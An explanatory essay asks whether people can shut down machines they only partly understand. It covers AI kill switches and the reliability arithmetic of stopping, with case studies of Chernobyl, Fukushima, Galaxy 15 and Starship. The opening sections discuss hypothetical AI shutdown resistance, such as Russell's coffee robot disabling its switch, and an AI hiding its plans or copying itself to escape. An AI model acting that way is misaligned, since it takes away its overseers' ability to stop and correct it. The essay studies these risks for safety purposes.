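# Can people shut down a machine they do not fully understand? Remote control, kill switches and the comparison with nuclear weapons

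## What it takes to stop a machine

A kill switch is a built-in means of stopping a system quickly, whatever it is doing. Power saws and escalators have one, and by 2026 politicians were debating whether the law should require one for artificial intelligence (AI). That debate raises the more general engineering question of whether operators can reliably stop a complex automated system when they know only part of its design. Operators of reactors, satellites, trading programs and airliners have all faced this question. Nuclear weapons are a common comparison. Some have a permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone from arming the weapon without authorization. Specialist teams also train to render safe a device they did not build, which means making sure it will not go off as intended.

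Computer scientists disagree about how hard it is to make an AI that people can shut down. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Ernest Davis of New York University said that designing an AI or a robot that people can turn off, and that cannot block them from doing so, is "not really all that difficult". He made exceptions for a system that has become very harmful to turn off, such as an AI running a power grid that fails without it, and for a machine that its makers maliciously design so that nobody can turn it off.

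In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) proposed building into a robot, out of its own reach, a mechanism that cuts the power when it receives a certain signal, "or, if you want something more dramatic, triggers a small grenade". He argued that this is easy because people build the robot, but he conceded that something can always go wrong.

A grenade does not help if a machine's operators realise too late that they need to stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that a machine can escape its operators' control by being faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. People may not understand what a machine was doing until long after it has finished, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also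 recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping charm in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it.

A machine might interfere with its own off switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has an incentive to disable the switch. Behavior by which an AI model prevents or delays its own shutdown is called shutdown resistance.

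In a 2019 exchange recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell called the argument a simple mathematical observation. Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything to it, and a person will switch it off on the way with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If it disables the person or the switch, its expected value is 1, which is larger for any p above zero.

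Yann LeCun, then Facebook's best-known AI researcher, replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a robot without safeguards in its objective, just as no carmaker would leave out the brakes. He added that the incentive disappears once the coffee has arrived, and anyone can then turn the robot off. In terms of the sum, a safeguard is a penalty c for interfering, and the robot leaves the switch alone as long as c is larger than p. This answers Russell's example, but it requires the designers to have foreseen every way of interfering and set a large enough penalty for each. Russell could point to a case in which designers got an objective wrong, since LeCun had just mentioned that Facebook used to maximize clicks and later gave that up. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a formal model with a different approach, in which the robot is unsure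 of what people want and so gains by letting them decide.

Davis is talking about the mechanism that stops the machine, Wiener about the information and time a person needs to use it, and Russell about what the machine may do in the meantime. A sound mechanism settles the first issue but not the other two.

### Knowing how it works and knowing how to stop it

People can stop a machine without understanding it, just as a driver can turn off an engine without knowing how it works. Davis's proposal relies on this fact, which is its best feature. Even the developers of today's large AI models cannot fully explain how a model arrives at a given answer, but cutting the power to a computer stops the program running on it whether or not anyone can explain that program.

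An engineer may know every line of a program and still be unable to stop it, because he cannot reach the computer it runs on or does not know that it has started to go wrong. Wiener compared this lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense where his limbs are, and so cannot stand up. An operator with a working switch but no reliable readings is in much the same state. The problem is worse with fast machines, but slow ones can cause it too. Wiener's other example was a bottle factory whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production.

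Davis wrote that running faster only saves time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that saving time is exactly the ability to worry about, since a machine thinking a million times faster than a person would get through about 115 years of work in an hour. That machine is imagined, but at that speed, an operator who hesitated for one minute would give it the equivalent of nearly two years to think.

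Turning a system off also does not always put it in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. A saw is safe once it is off, but an aircraft engine at 10,000 meters is safer running, even badly, and so is the AI in Davis's power grid. In 2014 his remedy was to keep controlling power grids and nuclear weapons with conventional programs whose behavior people understand very well. That is good advice, but it works only as long as everyone who runs a grid follows it.

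When a system is safe once it is off, engineers can make it fail-safe, so that a fault or a lost signal brings it to its safe state. A modern elevator, for example, needs electricity to hold its brake open, so the brake closes if the current fails. Engineers can also design a system to run only while it receives a keep-alive signal, which a train driver supplies by keeping a hand or foot on a control. A stop command, the instruction or action by which an operator tries to halt a system, never arrives if the line is dead, so the machine keeps running. By contrast, a machine that depends on a keep-alive signal stops whenever the line fails, even for a trivial reason, which is a nuisance on a train and could kill the patient on a heart-lung machine.

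### Five steps

To stop a machine, operators have to notice the problem, decide to stop the machine, reach it, have the command take effect, and keep the machine stopped. The kind of kill switch Davis describes helps mainly with reaching the machine and making the command work.

Operators can fail at the first step, noticing a problem, even when the machine isn't deceiving them, as in the bottle factory. A very capable AI might also deceive them. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that an AI smarter than people would have good reason to hide its plans until it could run somewhere else. This is a prediction about machines more capable than their operators, who can also miss problems in much less capable ones.

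The decision to stop a machine is easy to overlook because it involves no equipment. Someone must have the authority to stop it and be willing to accept the losses, and according to the same website, companies do not like to switch off a source of revenue. They also do not agree on when they should. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published in 2025 by the American policy research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds in the AI industry's safety frameworks for when an incident should set off an emergency response. One option is to decide in advance, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to step in.

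Whether operators can reach an AI depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs only on computers that its provider controls or rents, so the provider at least knows where to send the shutdown command. Turning off a customer's phone does not stop the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and no one has a list of the computers that hold a copy. Stopping the model may not be enough if it is an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, because a job it has started on another computer may keep running.

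A stop command can also reach the machine and do nothing, or do something other than what the button is labeled to do. Designers can test for this, but only if they test the stop under the conditions in which someone will need it. For example, testing an elevator's brake with an empty car does little to show whether it will hold a full one.

The last step is to keep the machine stopped. Many systems restart by themselves after an interruption or hand over to a backup, and sometimes a person turns the machine back on because work has piled up. Gruetzemacher strongly emphasizes this step. In that plan, responders first contain a runaway AI by cutting off the computers, networks or power it depends on, and then neutralize it. If they lift the containment before they have neutralized the AI, they have to start again, possibly with dormant copies on other devices. Writers on such incidents generally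 put detection and verification before this response and recovery after it. Gruetzemacher's plan leaves out detection and verification and covers response, recovery and making society more resilient. The full sequence roughly matches the five steps, except that it has no separate stage for the decision to act, although Gruetzemacher says the harshest measures would need authorization at the level of national security.

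### The arithmetic of a shutdown

A shutdown in which every step must succeed is a chain, and the mathematics of chains is old. A handbook of the US Department of Defense (DoD) traces what was probably the first reliability model to the German team behind the V-1 missile in the Second World War. Engineers now call it the series model. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and are independent of one another, the whole succeeds with probability

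P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a shutdown takes five independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the operator fails almost one time in four. For the shutdown to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

A program is much harder to stop when many copies of it are running. If there are 100 copies and each stop independently works 99% of the time, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average one copy survives, and if it can copy itself again, it could replace the others. For a 95% chance of stopping all 100, each stop would have to work 99.95% of the time.

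The same mathematics sometimes helps the operators. If a machine needs every one of its parts, they can stop it by disabling any one of them. Suppose it has five such parts and each attempt to disable one has a 50% chance of working. The chance that all five attempts fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the operators have about a 97% chance of stopping the machine even though each attempt is unreliable. The odds are lower if the machine has backups for those parts, and builders usually include backups because customers want machines that keep running.

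All these figures assume that failures are independent. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes this assumption for the series model. In practice it is often wrong. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several safeguards that people thought were independent. If two emergency stops each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But if both also draw on the same battery, and it is flat one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times what the designer expected. Adding a third and a fourth stop on the same battery hardly helps, because a flat battery still disables all of them one time in 1,000.

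The nuclear industry has long experience of common-cause failures, in which one cause affects several components at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from operating records and risk studies that these failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. They can also affect the breakers that shut a reactor down, and the NRC considered a proposal that would have had plant owners examine breaker failures for such causes. According to a technical note from the industry, *On the definition of common-cause failures*, these failures have occurred in virtually every complex technology that relies on redundancy, and specialists do not share a standard definition of them.

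A shared cause of failure can raise the chance of stopping every copy. PTC's *Product Rule*, from a software company's reliability manual, notes that when items in a chain fail only together, the chain is as reliable as a single item. If all 100 copies either obey or ignore the same command together, the chance of stopping every one rises from 37% to 99%. The average number of survivors is still one, but no copy survives in 99 attempts out of 100, and all 100 survive in the other. An operator might well prefer an occasional survivor to the risk of all 100 surviving.

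The chance of stopping the machine is the product of the chances of completing each of the five steps, but the steps also take time, and their total has to be shorter than the time the machine needs to do its damage. A team that completes every step without a mistake can still be too late, which was Wiener's point about the driver and the wall.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that got too dangerous. In response, he listed six properties that make any system hard to unplug. He considered only the mechanics and left aside Russell's question of what incentive the machine might have.

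Two of the properties make it hard to respond in time. A system may gain power too rapidly for anyone to react, or its growing power or harmful effects may be imperceptible until late. Foresight and quick reactions can each make up for a lack of the other. A third property is robustness. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious defect, so they deliberately build services that keep running when someone shuts down some of the machines. The fourth is dependence. Other valuable things depend on the system, as they do on a bank that is too big to fail, and the people who would lose them have reason to oppose a shutdown. The fifth is defence, which includes propaganda and legal protection as well as weapons and hacking. The last is expansion, the ability to grow or make copies, which is easy for software and tends to produce the other properties.

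Sourbut does not rank or quantify the six, and he says that enough of any one can be sufficient. He expected dependence to cause trouble first, perhaps as much through emotional attachment to AI systems as through economic need. He also asked who the "we" is in "we can always unplug it", and how those people would come to agree.

Davis's two exceptions seem too few compared with this list. His power grid is a case of dependence, and his malicious designer might build in any of the six. But honest designers also build in robustness, speed and ease of copying, because these help a program sell. His hidden grenade suits a robot with one body, but not a program that runs in several data centers, with spares. People may still be able to build a machine they can turn off, but they have to want that property enough to give up some others for it, and to keep wanting it after the machine has become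 useful.

Accidents and near misses are better evidence than imagined robots, provided we ask the same questions about each. We need to know what the operators knew about the system and about stopping it, what means of stopping it they had, and which of the five steps failed. We also need to know whether a single cause defeated more than one safeguard, and whether the event ended through the stop the designers had provided, through something the operators improvised, or because the machine ran out of whatever kept it going.

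## Chernobyl, 1986: a shutdown button that raised the power

At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, an engineer at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button of reactor number 4. The control rods began to move as commanded, but the power rose, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The accident killed 31 plant workers and emergency responders and forced 135,000 people from their homes, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, wrote that report, usually known as INSAG-1. The group revised its view of the causes in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), or INSAG-7, which also reprints two Soviet investigations from 1991.

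### Rods, graphite and water

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A uranium nucleus splits and releases neutrons, and some of these go on to split other nuclei. If each split causes on average exactly one more, the power stays constant. Engineers write k for this average and define the reactivity as

ρ = (k − 1) / k

The power rises when the reactivity, ρ, is above zero and falls when it is below zero. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers the reactivity and pulling them out raises it.

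People can control a reactor only because a small share of the neutrons, written β and less than 1%, appear late, up to about a minute after an atom splits. While the reactivity ρ is below β, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, so the power changes slowly enough for motors and people to respond. Above β, the reaction grows on the immediate neutrons alone, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

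The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a core 7 meters high and nearly 12 meters across. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, and water carries off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it boils into steam the reaction speeds up and boils more water. Other effects outweighed this one at high power, but not below about a fifth of full power. Studies after the accident, cited in INSAG-7, found that losing all the water from a core in normal use would have increased reactivity by four to five times β.

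The shutdown button, AZ-5, drove the rods down into the core from above. They moved at about 0.4 meters per second and took 18 seconds to travel the full distance, mainly because each had to push through the water in a narrow channel. The designers had hung graphite beneath the absorbing part of most rods. When an operator raised a rod, the graphite followed it into the core and kept water out, which gave the rod a stronger effect. But the graphite was only 4.5 meters long, so when the rod was fully raised, there were 1.25 meters of water at each end of the graphite.

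When such a rod started down, its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reactivity rose there, while the absorber was only beginning to enter the top of the core. At 0.4 meters per second, the graphite took about three seconds to cover the 1.25 meters. Engineers call this rise in reactivity during an emergency shutdown, or scram, the positive scram effect. Its size depended on how many rods started from the top and where in the core the power was concentrated.

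### The last hour

The crew was testing whether a turbine, once cut off from its steam, would spin long enough to run the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat; full power was 3,200. The grid controller in Kiev delayed the test for nine hours. Then, at 00:28, while an engineer was switching between control systems, the power fell from about 500 megawatts to about 30. At low power the fuel accumulates xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons strongly, so the crew had to pull out more rods to raise the power again. By about 01:00 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts and decided to run the test there.

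Hardly any rods now remained in the core. The operating reactivity margin measured roughly how many rods' worth of absorber was still inside. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately. Calculations after the accident put the margin at six to eight. According to the Soviet commission that reinvestigated the accident for the nuclear regulator, nobody in the control room knew the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operators thought of the margin as a way to keep the power even across the core, and did not know that the shutdown system depended on it.

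Two other conditions made things worse. Xenon had collected around the middle of the core, so the top and bottom halves were running almost as separate reactors. The cooling water was also entering only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a little extra heat would make a lot of steam.

At 01:23:04 the crew shut off the steam to the turbine. As the turbine slowed, so did four of the eight pumps, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15%. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the AZ-5 shutdown button. Three seconds later, with the power already past 530 megawatts, alarms came on because it was too high and rising too fast. At 01:23:49 another alarm signalled high pressure in the space around the fuel channels, a sign that at least one had burst. The rods jammed about halfway down. The engineer's log for 01:24 records severe shocks.

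Calculations cited by the commission show that the button's effect depended heavily on the state of the reactor. At a margin of about 30 rods, pressing it would have cut the reactivity strongly. At 15, the cut during the first six seconds would have been smaller than β. At 7, the button added reactivity for the first eight seconds. In the commission's reconstruction, a power surge in the lower core broke up some of the fuel, and the water around it flashed into steam, which then added reactivity throughout the reactor.

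The explosions, not the operators, ended the chain reaction by wrecking the core. Large amounts of radioactive material kept escaping for about nine days.

### A known fault

Engineers had measured the positive scram effect in November and December 1983, while starting up the first unit at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the project's scientific manager, warned that a closer analysis would probably turn up other dangerous situations. In 1984 the chief design organization told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and to keep the others at least half a meter inside the core. It neither imposed the limit nor corrected the rods. INSAG-7 attributes this to many people believing that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The limit might not have been enough, since by the commission's estimate it still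 allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

The plants had received a notice, but nobody had explained to the operators what it meant for them, a problem that pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX would also face. At Chernobyl this gap in their knowledge made the safety rule dangerous. The rule required an immediate shutdown when the margin fell to 15, but with too few rods in the core, a shutdown could destroy the reactor. The commission thought that from about 00:30 the crew could not have used the emergency system without damaging the core, but it wanted further studies to confirm this. If that is right, an operator who noticed the low margin and pressed the button at once might only have caused the accident sooner.

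The system was slow partly for commercial reasons. The designers wrote that the traditional abrupt shutdown was unacceptable because RBMK stations supplied a large share of the power on their grids. In most emergencies, their system instead lowered the power in a controlled way and kept the plant running. The commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the grid.

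### Two verdicts from the same group

INSAG's 1986 report, INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that August. It concluded that the operators' errors and violations were "the major factors". According to the report, the power was already climbing when the shift foreman ordered the shutdown, and the control rods were too slow and too far out of the core to stop the rise. The report does not suggest that pressing the shutdown button did any harm.

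The Soviet experts had not mentioned the fault in the rods, although V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute had blamed it and the design of the core in a letter to his director five days after the accident. Foreign analysts independently proposed the rods as a cause, some of them because they found it hard to reproduce the power surge from steam alone. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987.

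In INSAG-7 the group withdrew several of its charges. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had authorized the crew to switch off the emergency cooling system. The crew had also blocked an automatic signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped. In 1986 INSAG had written that this signal would have saved the reactor, but it now thought the signal might well have destroyed the reactor half a minute earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods into the same core.

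INSAG still criticized the operators. They had let the margin fall too low, and when they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test without stopping to think. With nearly all the rods at the top, a shutdown would have started slowly even if the rods had been well designed. These criticisms are fair, but the later report is the better guide because in 1986 INSAG judged the operators without knowing that the shutdown button could raise the power.

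### What remains in dispute

The commission could not establish why the engineer pressed AZ-5. It found no rise in power during the first half-minute of the test and nothing in the readings that called for action, which contradicts the 1986 account. The reactor was due to close for maintenance, and the operating rules listed AZ-5 as one way to finish a planned shutdown, so he may simply have been ending the test.

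It is also unclear how much of the surge came from the rods. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 explanations, including sabotage and several kinds of hydrogen explosion, with the recorded data, and only the rod effect fitted. But when three Soviet computer models simulated that effect, the power rose to about 3.5, 9 and 80 times its starting level. From 200 megawatts, that means peaks of roughly 700, 1,800 and 16,000 megawatts, and only the last is above the reactor's normal full power. All three models showed heat building up in parts of the core, which can wreck fuel even at a modest total power. None of them reproduced the alarms that came on after three seconds.

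Researchers at the institute that had designed the reactor concluded that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, and that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. The commission rejected this, pointing out that the results were extremely sensitive to the starting conditions. In one study, a 20% change in the assumed distribution of power roughly doubled the surge. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust both the institute's calculation and the opposing ones.

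Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, thought even the revised report was wrong. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Nuclear Engineering International, 1995), he denied that the high flow rate had brought water at the bottom of the core close to boiling.

INSAG called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but added that the truth may never be known for certain. It argued that this uncertainty hardly matters, because the defect existed and could have caused the accident. That is the right way to judge whether a stop command can be trusted.

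### Repairing the stop

Soviet engineers replaced the rods with a version that had a longer absorbing section and left no column of water beneath the graphite. They cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added a separate system of 24 fast rods that insert in less than 2.5 seconds, and tested it at full scale at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988. The margin at which operators must shut down the reactor rose from 15 rods to 30, and a display in the control room now showed it. The lowest permitted power for steady running became 700 megawatts. The commission noted that engineers had proposed several of these changes before the accident.

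The narrow lesson is that a stop command is part of the design and can fail in a state in which nobody has tested it. Engineers had found the fault in AZ-5 during startup tests, but nobody had worked out what the button would do at low power, with used fuel, a lot of xenon and almost every control rod fully withdrawn.

### Fukushima: off, but not yet safe

When a huge earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the rods went into the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi as designed and stopped the chain reactions. But the radioactive products of fission kept giving off heat, about 6 or 7% of full power at first and still around 1% an hour later, which was more than 20 megawatts in each of the two larger reactors. Within an hour of the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, a common-cause failure, and all three cores melted over the next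 few days.

Control rods cannot turn off this heat. Operators have to carry it away, which takes pumps, power and water long after the reactor has stopped. The Chernobyl test addressed part of this problem. It was meant to show that the pumps would keep running through the first moments of a blackout.

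## Galaxy 15, 2010: a satellite that ignored commands

On 5 April 2010, Galaxy 15, a communications satellite run by Intelsat, stopped responding to its controllers and stopped sending them data about its condition. Intelsat sent it at least 150,000 commands in under four weeks, but none had any effect, whereas the stop command at Chernobyl had at least moved the rods. The satellite drifted in this state for more than eight months with its transmitter still working.

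Galaxy 15 was a box less than two meters across with a pair of solar panels, built by the American manufacturer Orbital Sciences. It had been in space since 2005, in geostationary orbit 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same spot. Its main customers were North American television broadcasters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also used a separate transmitter on board to improve the accuracy of aircraft navigation.

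### Alive but deaf

Controllers fly a satellite by radio. A ground station sends up a command, and the satellite's baseband unit decodes it and passes it to the thrusters, the transmitter or some other part. Measurements of the satellite's condition, called telemetry, come back the same way.

The television relay did not depend on that unit. Galaxy 15 was a "bent pipe" satellite, which picks up a signal from the ground, amplifies it and sends it back down without interpreting it. It also kept its antennas pointed at the Earth and its panels at the Sun without help from the ground. The satellite therefore had power and kept relaying signals, but no instruction from outside could change what it was doing.

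The commands almost certainly reached Galaxy 15, although they had no effect, because the satellite was still relaying customers' signals in the same band. Controllers sent commands at 6,420.5 megahertz, according to Intelsat's *Request for Special Temporary Authority to Drift and Operate Galaxy 15* (2011), and the relay handled signals between 5,952 and 6,425 megahertz. Intelsat could normally have switched the relay off by command, but the command had to go through the faulty electronics.

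Intelsat owned the satellite and had its manufacturer's engineers to help, so ignorance of the design was not the main obstacle. But they had no telemetry and had to work out the satellite's condition from outside. Its continuing transmissions showed that it had power. Telescopes could have told them more. *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis* (Hall, 2011) reports measurements from New Mexico and Hawaii in which the satellite's brightness rose and fell in the same pattern night after night, which meant that it was still holding its orientation.

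### Why a dead satellite would have been easier

Earth's slightly uneven gravity pulls geostationary satellites east or west, so controllers regularly push them back into place. An uncorrected satellite tends to drift toward one of two points, at 105° west and 75° east, where more than 160 had collected by 2010, according to SpaceNews. Galaxy 15 drifted east from 133° west. Operators were used to dead satellites, which take up room but do not transmit.

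Unlike a dead satellite, a drifting satellite that still transmits can interfere with its neighbors' signals. When a ground station aims at one satellite, its beam also reaches others nearby. If Galaxy 15 drifted into the beam, it would pick up signals meant for its neighbor and rebroadcast them, and the two transmissions could interfere at the customers' dishes. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, a briefing to a United Nations committee, compared this to an "open microphone".

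The first satellite in Galaxy 15's path was AMC-11, at 131° west, which belonged to Intelsat's biggest competitor, SES of Luxembourg. SES expected Galaxy 15 to come within half a degree of AMC-11 on 23 May and to leave around 7 June. After the failure, the two companies had about seven weeks to prepare.

### Up to 200,000 commands

By 30 April Intelsat and Orbital had sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands, or one every 11 to 14 seconds on average. At first they were trying to get the satellite back into service. They also asked other manufacturers for ideas, because nothing like this had happened before.

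Repeating a command helps only if each attempt has a separate chance of working. If each command had independently had even a one in 10,000 chance of working, the chance of all 150,000 failing would have been about one in three million. They all failed because they depended on the same electronics, which makes this a common-cause failure.

Intelsat planned to send a much stronger signal for about half an hour on 3 May, this time to force a complete shutdown even if it ruined the satellite. The company intended to try only once, because such a powerful signal could disturb other satellites and a second attempt was unlikely to do any better. The attempt failed, according to Space.com's *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*.

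After that, the operators worked around the satellite. SES planned to move AMC-11 as far out of the way as it could without losing its customers, and to send their signals through ground stations with larger antennas. Intelsat worked out similar procedures for the satellites farther along Galaxy 15's path. SpaceNews reported in January 2011 that there had been 15 of these flybys. Intelsat's ground stations handled 12, mostly with a 19-meter antenna in Clarksburg, Maryland, and other operators' stations handled three. Galaxy 15 twice came within 0.4 degrees of another satellite. That is still nearly 300 kilometers, but Intelsat said nobody had ever tried it with communications satellites.

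These measures worked well. Weeden records one brief outage, on 6 December, in a feed that supplied satellite data to the US National Weather Service. The FAA lost more, because midway through the drift Galaxy 15 was too far out of position to provide the expected navigation service for air traffic in Alaska. Intelsat expected to spend less than $1 million on engineers' time and ground stations. It had a spare satellite in orbit, Galaxy 12. Its competitors were also willing to help because, as the head of SES's satellite division said, "we could be in the same position tomorrow".

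### The battery runs down

Intelsat expected the satellite to shut down eventually without a command. Galaxy 15 kept itself pointed by changing the speed of spinning wheels inside it. The wheels gradually sped up as they countered outside forces that would otherwise turn the satellite, so controllers ordered a maneuver from time to time to slow them down. Without those orders, the wheels would reach their top speed and the satellite would lose its aim. Its panels would then turn away from the Sun, and its batteries would drain.

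The engineers knew how this would happen but not when. In April they expected it in late July or early August. They later moved the estimate to the end of summer, and finally to between 28 November and 29 December. In October, Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites' broadcasting ability* (2010) attributed the delay to time the satellite had spent in the Earth's shadow, which slowed the build-up in the wheels.

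The wheels reached their limit on 17 December. The satellite lost its lock on the Earth, and the relay soon shut off for lack of power. The batteries took another six days to run down. Intelsat's engineers believed that the wheels were overloaded for only half of each day, so the satellite probably steadied itself and recharged a little during the other half. When the batteries were empty on 23 December, the command unit reset, "as it was designed to do", in Intelsat's words. Soon afterwards Galaxy 15 began accepting commands.

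Restoring control required turning the unit off and on again, which nobody on the ground could do. The engineers had realised months earlier that a flat battery would probably restore control, but they had no way to drain it. A satellite with a weaker power system would have been easier to recover because its battery would have run down sooner.

### A static shock

In January 2011, Intelsat announced that a discharge of static electricity had probably upset the software in the baseband unit. A review board from Intelsat, Orbital and the Aerospace Corporation was still finishing its report. The hardware was sound, since the satellite worked normally after the reset. *Space weather conditions during the Galaxy 15 spacecraft anomaly* (Loto'aniu, Singer and colleagues, 2016) describes the reported fault more precisely as a lockup of a programmable chip in that unit.

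The source of the charge is less clear. Orbital first blamed a solar storm, and Intelsat later ruled out any influence from the Sun. But Denig (2010), of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that a large magnetic disturbance near the satellite 48 minutes before the failure sharply increased the number of energetic particles there. Such particles are known to charge satellites. Intelsat's own head of satellite operations, Tobias Nassif, also thought the energy came from outside the spacecraft. The disturbance is a plausible source, though the timing alone does not prove it.

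The engineers wrote three software patches, mainly to keep the satellite responding to commands after a similar discharge and to shut off its relay if it received no suitable command for 21 days. According to Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, Intelsat sent the patches to its other satellites of the same type in October 2010, two months before it could load anything onto Galaxy 15. Orbital also reinforced components on the satellites it had yet to launch.

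If Galaxy 15 had carried that timer from the start, its relay would have stopped transmitting on 26 April, almost four weeks before the satellite came near AMC-11.

### The same satellite, twelve years later

On 10 August 2022 Intelsat lost contact with Galaxy 15 again. It regained command by another route on 14 August but lost it the next day. Intelsat said a single space weather event had probably locked up both of the satellite's baseband units, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022).

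This time, Intelsat told the regulator that the relay would shut off automatically if no command arrived by 31 August, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). That date is 21 days after the first failure, so the deadline was very probably set by the timer from 2010. The relay did shut off that day, according to Rainbow (2022), and Intelsat moved all its customers to another satellite. In 2010 the relay had kept running for 256 days.

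The patch meant to keep the satellite responsive either failed or met a fault it was not designed for. The timer worked anyway because nobody had to identify the fault in advance. But it did not make the satellite completely safe, since Galaxy 15 kept drifting and other operators still had to make sure that nothing hit it.

### Commands and silence

If a link is down 3% of the time, a remote stop command will fail 3% of the time only if the link fails for reasons unrelated to the danger. On Galaxy 15, the same fault made the satellite a threat and blocked the command, so the chance of failure was close to 100%.

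A keep-alive signal avoids this problem, but the machine may stop unnecessarily when the link breaks for a harmless reason. A designer can balance the two risks by choosing how long the signal must be absent before the machine stops.

Suppose the link fails λ times a year for harmless reasons, and the failures last m days on average, with long ones exponentially rarer than short ones. If the machine stops after T days of silence, the number of mistaken stops per year is about

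λ × e^(−T/m)

With ten failures a year that last a day on average, a limit of one day causes between three and four mistaken stops a year. A limit of three days causes one every two years, and a limit of a week causes about one a century. But a longer limit also gives a machine that has actually gone wrong more time to do damage. The limit should be much longer than an ordinary interruption and shorter than the time the machine needs to cause harm. For Galaxy 15, that range was wide, because the satellite took seven weeks to reach its first neighbor.

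A keep-alive system can still fail to shut down a machine in two ways. The timer is part of the machine and can break like any other part. And if a program on the ground sends the signal automatically, the machine will keep running until somebody notices the problem and stops the program. This second weakness matters for the keep-alive signals that some people have proposed for AI chips.

### Starship's forty seconds

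For a rocket, there may be no good time limit on a lost signal. A rocket that veers off course can threaten people within seconds, and an ordinary radio dropout can last as long. If the rocket needed a constant signal from the ground, a brief dropout could destroy it even when nothing else was wrong. Launch companies have traditionally had an operator watch the flight and send a destruct command if needed, though nuclear missiles in service can't be destroyed remotely in this way. More recently, as Aerospace America explains, some companies have given the decision to an onboard computer. The decision then doesn't depend on a radio link, but the computer could destroy a good rocket by mistake.

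SpaceX used such a system on the first flight of Starship, the largest rocket ever to fly, on 20 April 2023. Leaking propellant caused fires at the tail of the booster, which cut the connection to the main flight computer. The booster lost contact with most of its engines, and the rocket went out of control. It reached about 39 kilometers, lost altitude and began to tumble. The onboard system then issued the destruct command, and all the detonators fired "as expected", according to a company statement that Tesla Oracle reprinted.

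The explosives were supposed to rupture the propellant tanks and break up the rocket almost at once, but it stayed largely intact. In its letter closing the investigation, the FAA (2023) mentions an "unexpected delay" but not its length. SpaceX's statement puts the breakup at 237.474 seconds after ignition but does not give the time of the command. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds and called that "way too long", according to MyRGV (2023), a Texas news site. If he was right, the command came about 197 seconds after ignition.

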